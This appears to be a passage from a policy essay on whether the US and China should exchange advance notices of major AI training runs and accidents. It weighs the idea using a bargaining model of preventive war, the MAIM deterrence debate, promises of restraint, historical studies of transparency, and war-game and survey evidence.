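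Fearon stresses that such a war happens "despite (and in fact partially because of)" the two sides' agreement about relative power. The declining country attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, though it may not expect an invasion. A notice that truthfully announces a large coming gain in power could therefore create the agreement that leads to war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's explanations to AI and argues that untrustworthy promises are the larger danger.

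### When a rival would attack

The same kind of message can have opposite effects. Suppose a rival rates its future on a scale from 0 to 1. If it attacks the leading country's AI project now, it expects 0.4. If it waits, it gets 0.2 if the project produces a decisive breakthrough and 0.5 if it doesn't.

Let q be the rival's estimate of the chance of a breakthrough. Waiting is worth 0.2q + 0.5(1 − q), or 0.5 − 0.3q. Attacking is worth 0.4, so the rival does better to attack when q is above one third.

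A rival that puts the chance at 0.6 expects only 0.32 from waiting, so it will attack. An honest notice that lowers its estimate to 0.2 would prevent the attack by raising the value of waiting to 0.44. But a rival that starts at 0.2 will wait, and an equally honest notice that raises its estimate to 0.6 would cause it to attack.

If the notices are always accurate, the rival learns for certain whether a breakthrough is coming. This makes an alarmed rival less likely to attack and a calm one more likely to. Without notices, the rival that starts out putting the probability of a breakthrough at 0.6 always attacks. With them, it attacks only when the breakthrough is real, which is 60 per cent of the time. The rival that starts at 0.2 never attacks without notices, but attacks 20 per cent of the time with them.

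The rival gains from the information in both cases. Even the calm rival's expected result rises from 0.44 to 0.48, because it can now attack only when it needs to. A rival will therefore ask for notices, and a country that really has a breakthrough will be reluctant to send one. That country could stay silent or send the same reassuring message that a country without a breakthrough would send. If the rival expects false reassurance, it will stop believing the message.

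Notice before a training run gives the two governments time to talk, but the rival could still sabotage the run. Notice afterward is safer for the sender, because by then the company could have copied the model to several places. The sender will therefore want to delay notice, while the rival will want it early enough to be able to intervene.

Accident notices mostly avoid this problem because they reveal little about who will be stronger next year. They can still contain alarming details, such as what a stolen model can do. A sender should include those details when the recipient needs them to defend itself, but it need not say how far ahead its best laboratory is.

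Accident notices may weaken the incentive to race. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled two countries developing AI that can replace human thinking in most important tasks. Each chooses between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one without seeing the other's choice. When being first is worth more than the added risk, both tend to speed up. When the risk is greater, they may still race, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable. Abraham and her colleagues conclude that co-ordination must rest on common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each country knows them and knows that the other does too. An honest report of a serious accident would supply some of that knowledge, while announcing a major success would strengthen the incentive to race.

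### Sabotage and Schmidt's notice rule

The example fits *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Schmidt, Wang and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. They expect states to sabotage any rival that seems close to AI dominance, first with covert operations and cyberattacks, and as a last resort with physical attacks on data centres. They call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Fear of losing its AI project is supposed to stop any state from trying to achieve dominance.

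MAIM is hard to reconcile with Schmidt's own rule that whoever is about to train something completely new must tell the other side. Under MAIM, the other side may want to sabotage such a system, and it would learn from the notice when to start. A government that took both ideas seriously would hide its most important project and give notice only of its ordinary ones.

Schmidt's rule could support MAIM, because sabotage deters only if each side can see roughly what the other is doing. A country that mistakes an ordinary project for a bid for dominance may attack needlessly. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) calls for transparency, verification and talks about which activities would provoke a response. It draws the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Notice that people still direct a company's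 research could therefore prevent a mistaken attack. The rule works fairly well with MAIM below that line, but very badly above it.

Critics doubt that the threat behind MAIM would work. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM lacks a line as unmistakable as a nuclear attack is in nuclear deterrence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* finds that the current proposal does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Michael Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also expects intelligence about a rival's progress to be too poor to justify starting a war. He and two colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

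*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence would become dangerously unstable if AI projects became very hard to hack or infiltrate, because it would then rest on threats of missile attack alone.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the fear comes from the race itself and would exist without their doctrine. They also think a deterrent can work without an exact threshold. American generals have said they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested where the threshold is. They answer the objection that a recursion could finish within days or weeks by saying that most projections put it at months or years.

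They are right that the fear does not depend on the doctrine. But a vague line is riskier when the forbidden act looks like normal business. Everyone can tell when the power grid has failed, but a laboratory that automates its research a little more each month may cross the line before its own managers realize it. Mazarr expects this kind of gradual, uneven progress. Anyone giving notice would then have to report a trend, and officials would have to argue about how much automation is too much.

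Small attacks are a more realistic worry than a bombing campaign. An attacker who expects to stay hidden is hard to deter with threats of retaliation, as Karl Mueller of RAND points out in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A notice that named a site and a start date would be most useful to that kind of attacker, which is another reason to leave both out.

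### How much a rival has to fear

The example's result depends on the 0.2 that the rival gets if it waits and the breakthrough comes. Thirty years after his article, Fearon argued in Kreps and colleagues' collection that an AI lead is unlikely to be that decisive against a nuclear power. To disarm such a country, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons all at once, without a rehearsal. Even a perfect missile defence would not be enough, because a desperate country could smuggle its bombs in. North Korea's nuclear weapons protect it from invasion despite its tiny economy.

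If Fearon is right, a rival with secure nuclear forces might expect 0.4 or more even after an American breakthrough. In the example, it would then gain nothing by attacking, however likely the breakthrough was, so Washington could safely announce its progress. Fearon admits that a leader might believe a first strike would win, and that countries may take dangerous steps to restore their deterrent.

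Mueller thinks leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than its actual capabilities. He advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military power, but notes that companies have strong incentives to oversell it to investors. Rival leaders would have to weigh a reassuring notice from the State Department against chief executives' promises to transform the world.

For now, China seems closer to the calm rival than the alarmed one. According to Mazarr, most reports on Chinese officials' thinking suggest they see a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Mueller suggests Beijing might even be content to let the Americans build AGI first, then make better use of it than they do. If so, advance notice may prevent few mistaken attacks, and a dramatic notice could do harm. This could change quickly if Chinese leaders came to think a decisive threshold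 was near.

Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, argues the opposite. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when nobody knows how far the others have got. Visible progress, in her view, would let rivals adjust their expectations steadily. This is a good argument for routine notices, because a government that hears about each large run is less likely to discover suddenly that it is far behind. But Kreps concedes that if one country is open and the other is not, the open one may lose out.

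### Promises of restraint

If the danger comes from what a rival expects the leader to do with its power, the leader could try to change that expectation. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it could.

In the example, suppose such a promise raised the rival's result after a breakthrough from 0.2 to 0.35. Waiting would then be worth 0.5 − 0.15q, and the rival would attack only if it put the chance of a breakthrough above two thirds. The notice that raised its estimate from 0.2 to 0.6 would no longer cause an attack. The promise can have this effect even if the rival doesn't fully believe it, which is why Patell and Guest think restraint is more feasible when the rival is unsure about American capabilities and intentions.

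They acknowledge that the promise would be hard to make credible. Spending money to prove good intentions does not work well, because an aggressive country would gain even more than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive attack, and so would gladly spend as much. A government that has become far stronger than all others may not care much about damage to its reputation. Leaders can also be replaced, or can change their minds once they have the power.

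One of their more speculative ideas is to keep many American AI chips in a foreign country that could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its word. They acknowledge that the United States seems very unlikely to accept anything like this today. More ordinary measures include regular diplomacy, which gives a rival repeated chances to judge whether American aims are changing, and tighter congressional control over first strikes.

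Patell and Guest also warn that new rules for secret AI weapons, while they could reassure a rival, could reveal that such weapons are coming. Notices carry the same danger. If a state promises never to use a secret weapon against its rival, the rival will want to know what the weapon is.

Mazarr proposes that both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. He combines this promise with better intelligence, continued investment and, above all, the ability to withstand attacks and accidents. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on making the AI industry more resilient. In the example, if better protection cut the value of attacking from 0.4 to 0.3, the threshold would again rise from one third to two thirds.

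The leading country can make its AI projects harder to sabotage even if its rival doesn't trust it, which is an advantage over relying on promises. The best time to start sending advance notices is probably once the projects they describe are hard to sabotage. But Mueller notes that a country cannot maximize its protection and also reassure others by staying vulnerable. If the leader becomes completely safe from interference, its rival loses one way of holding it to its word.

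### Transparency in past crises

Historical research gives some support to both sides. In *The Surprising Logic of Transparency* (1999), Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord compared historical crises and found that openness about governments' aims and abilities often made crises worse. Open political systems produce a lot of noise, the press gives more attention to threats than to quiet offers, and foreign leaders pick out the statements that confirm what they already fear.

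Finel and Lord mainly studied the openness of whole political systems, including newspapers and parliamentary debates. A confidential message between two duty officers contains far less noise, so their finding is a stronger argument against publishing AI notices than against sending them privately. It also suggests that a private notice may fail if politicians are making more prominent public statements at the same time.

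In *Promoting Peace with Information* (2007), Dan Lindley compared deliberate efforts to provide information in the Concert of Europe, the system of meetings among the great powers after the Napoleonic Wars, and in United Nations operations in Cyprus, the Golan Heights, Namibia and Cambodia. Information helped most when it answered a specific rumour and came from someone the listeners trusted. It helped less when the parties already had good information of their own. In the Concert, it sometimes made threats more effective instead of reassuring anyone.

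A quick correction can work well. In November 1989, days before the election that led to Namibia's independence, South Africa's foreign minister announced that his government had intercepted UN messages about a coming guerrilla invasion. The UN said the messages were fakes, and he soon withdrew the claim. But the UN had its own monitors in Namibia, which Washington and Beijing would not have inside each other's AI companies.

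Virginia Page Fortna's *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) is a statistical study of how long peace lasted after ceasefires in wars between states from 1946 to 1997. She accounted for conditions that make peace easier or harder to keep, such as how deadly the war was and whether one side clearly won. Peace lasted longer after stronger agreements. Demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, outside guarantees and joint commissions for settling disputes all seemed to help.

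Most of those measures require much more of governments than a notice does. The joint commissions are the closest to what Washington and Beijing are discussing, and they resemble the neglected duty to answer more than the duty to notify. The countries she studied had also just fought each other, so the results may not apply to rivals trying to avoid a first war. Leaders' hotlines are too few and too rarely used for similar statistics to show much about them.

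### War games and survey experiments

Researchers can vary what players know in a war game, which they can't do with historical crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a war game with 580 players and published the results as *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). Teams acted as the government of a fictional country in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. Some learned that they had a secret way to launch a cyberattack on the rival's nuclear command system, and some learned that their own system was vulnerable to such an attack.

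Players who knew about their own weakness did not rush to use nuclear weapons, which eases the fear that alarming news leads straight to an attack. Players who were confident in their secret weapon were more dangerous, because they were more willing to attack the rival's nuclear forces. But some players who knew of their weakness wanted to automate nuclear launches or let commanders order them without the leader. A notice about a powerful AI system could likewise leave the recipient calm that day but lead it to make its forces more dangerous over the following year.

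In the *Intelligence Rising* games, players act as governments and companies in an AI race as the technology advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, reviews 43 games played over four years. Races were often destabilising, and sudden crises could change their course. Players repeatedly reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. These findings are the organisers' observations, not the results of a controlled experiment, so they are more useful for identifying what could go wrong than for estimating how often it would.

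Kreps hopes that advanced AI could help governments predict how a rival will read their actions. In principle, officials could test a draft notice on a model before sending it. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), an early comparison of models with people, Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play a fictional US-China crisis and then had language models simulate the same teams. The models could respond more aggressively than the experts, and their responses shifted with changes in the scenario. Newer models may do better, but officials would need to check their responses against those of real people before relying on them.

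Survey experiments suggest that reassurance tends to persuade the people who need it least. *The Price of Peace* (2020), by Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun, reports two such experiments on the American public, using the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Signs of good intentions that required sacrifices from Iran hardly moved suspicious people but did persuade the less suspicious, so opinions grew further apart. A notice from Washington might similarly persuade the Chinese officials who already favour talks, while those planning for war might see it as a trick.

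Other experiments are more encouraging. Patell and Guest cite one study in which a reputation for restraint made reassurances more believable, and another in which the political damage from breaking a promise had the same effect. If these findings hold, a government should build a record of accurate notices on small matters before it needs to be believed on a large one. None of these games or surveys tested a notice about an AI system, and members of the public answering a questionnaire are under much less pressure than officials in a crisis.

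### Improving relations and selective notices

A long, peaceful record under a notice rule can mislead, because rivals may sign such rules when relations are already improving. Consider a hypothetical 100 pairs of rivals, half with improving relations and half with worsening ones. Over ten years, 10 per cent of the improving pairs and 30 per cent of the worsening pairs have a serious crisis. If 40 of the improving pairs but only 10 of the worsening pairs sign a notice rule that has no effect, the 50 pairs with the rule will have 7 crises and the 50 without it will have 13, so the rule will appear to cut the risk almost in half.

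Jana von Stein found a case of this in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), a statistical study of the International Monetary Fund treaty's rule against restricting certain payments. Countries that accepted the rule mostly obeyed it. But once she allowed for the conditions that had led them to accept it, including ones researchers cannot observe directly, the commitment itself seemed to have little effect.

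The same doubt applies to the fall in naval incidents after 1972, the launch notices of 1988 and the AI channel, which Washington and Beijing agreed to at a friendly summit. Selection can also bias the evidence the other way. Governments sometimes sign because a crisis has frightened them, as Washington and Moscow did after the Cuban missile crisis. A useful rule may then look like a failure because it covers the most dangerous pairs of rivals.

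Watching what happens when relations sour is therefore more informative than comparing countries with and without a rule. If notices keep arriving and the recipient still changes its behaviour because of them, warm relations cannot explain the change. The Soviet navy changed its behaviour in response to the American complaint in 1983, when relations were poor. India and Pakistan have also kept exchanging nuclear lists through periods of poor relations, but nobody can show that the lists have changed a decision.

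Governments also choose which notices to send. They will report an accident that makes them look innocent more readily than one that exposes a secret programme or a large lead, so the notices outsiders hear about will tend to be the calming ones. To judge a US-China rule fairly, researchers would also need to know about the events each government decided not to report, which may stay secret for decades.
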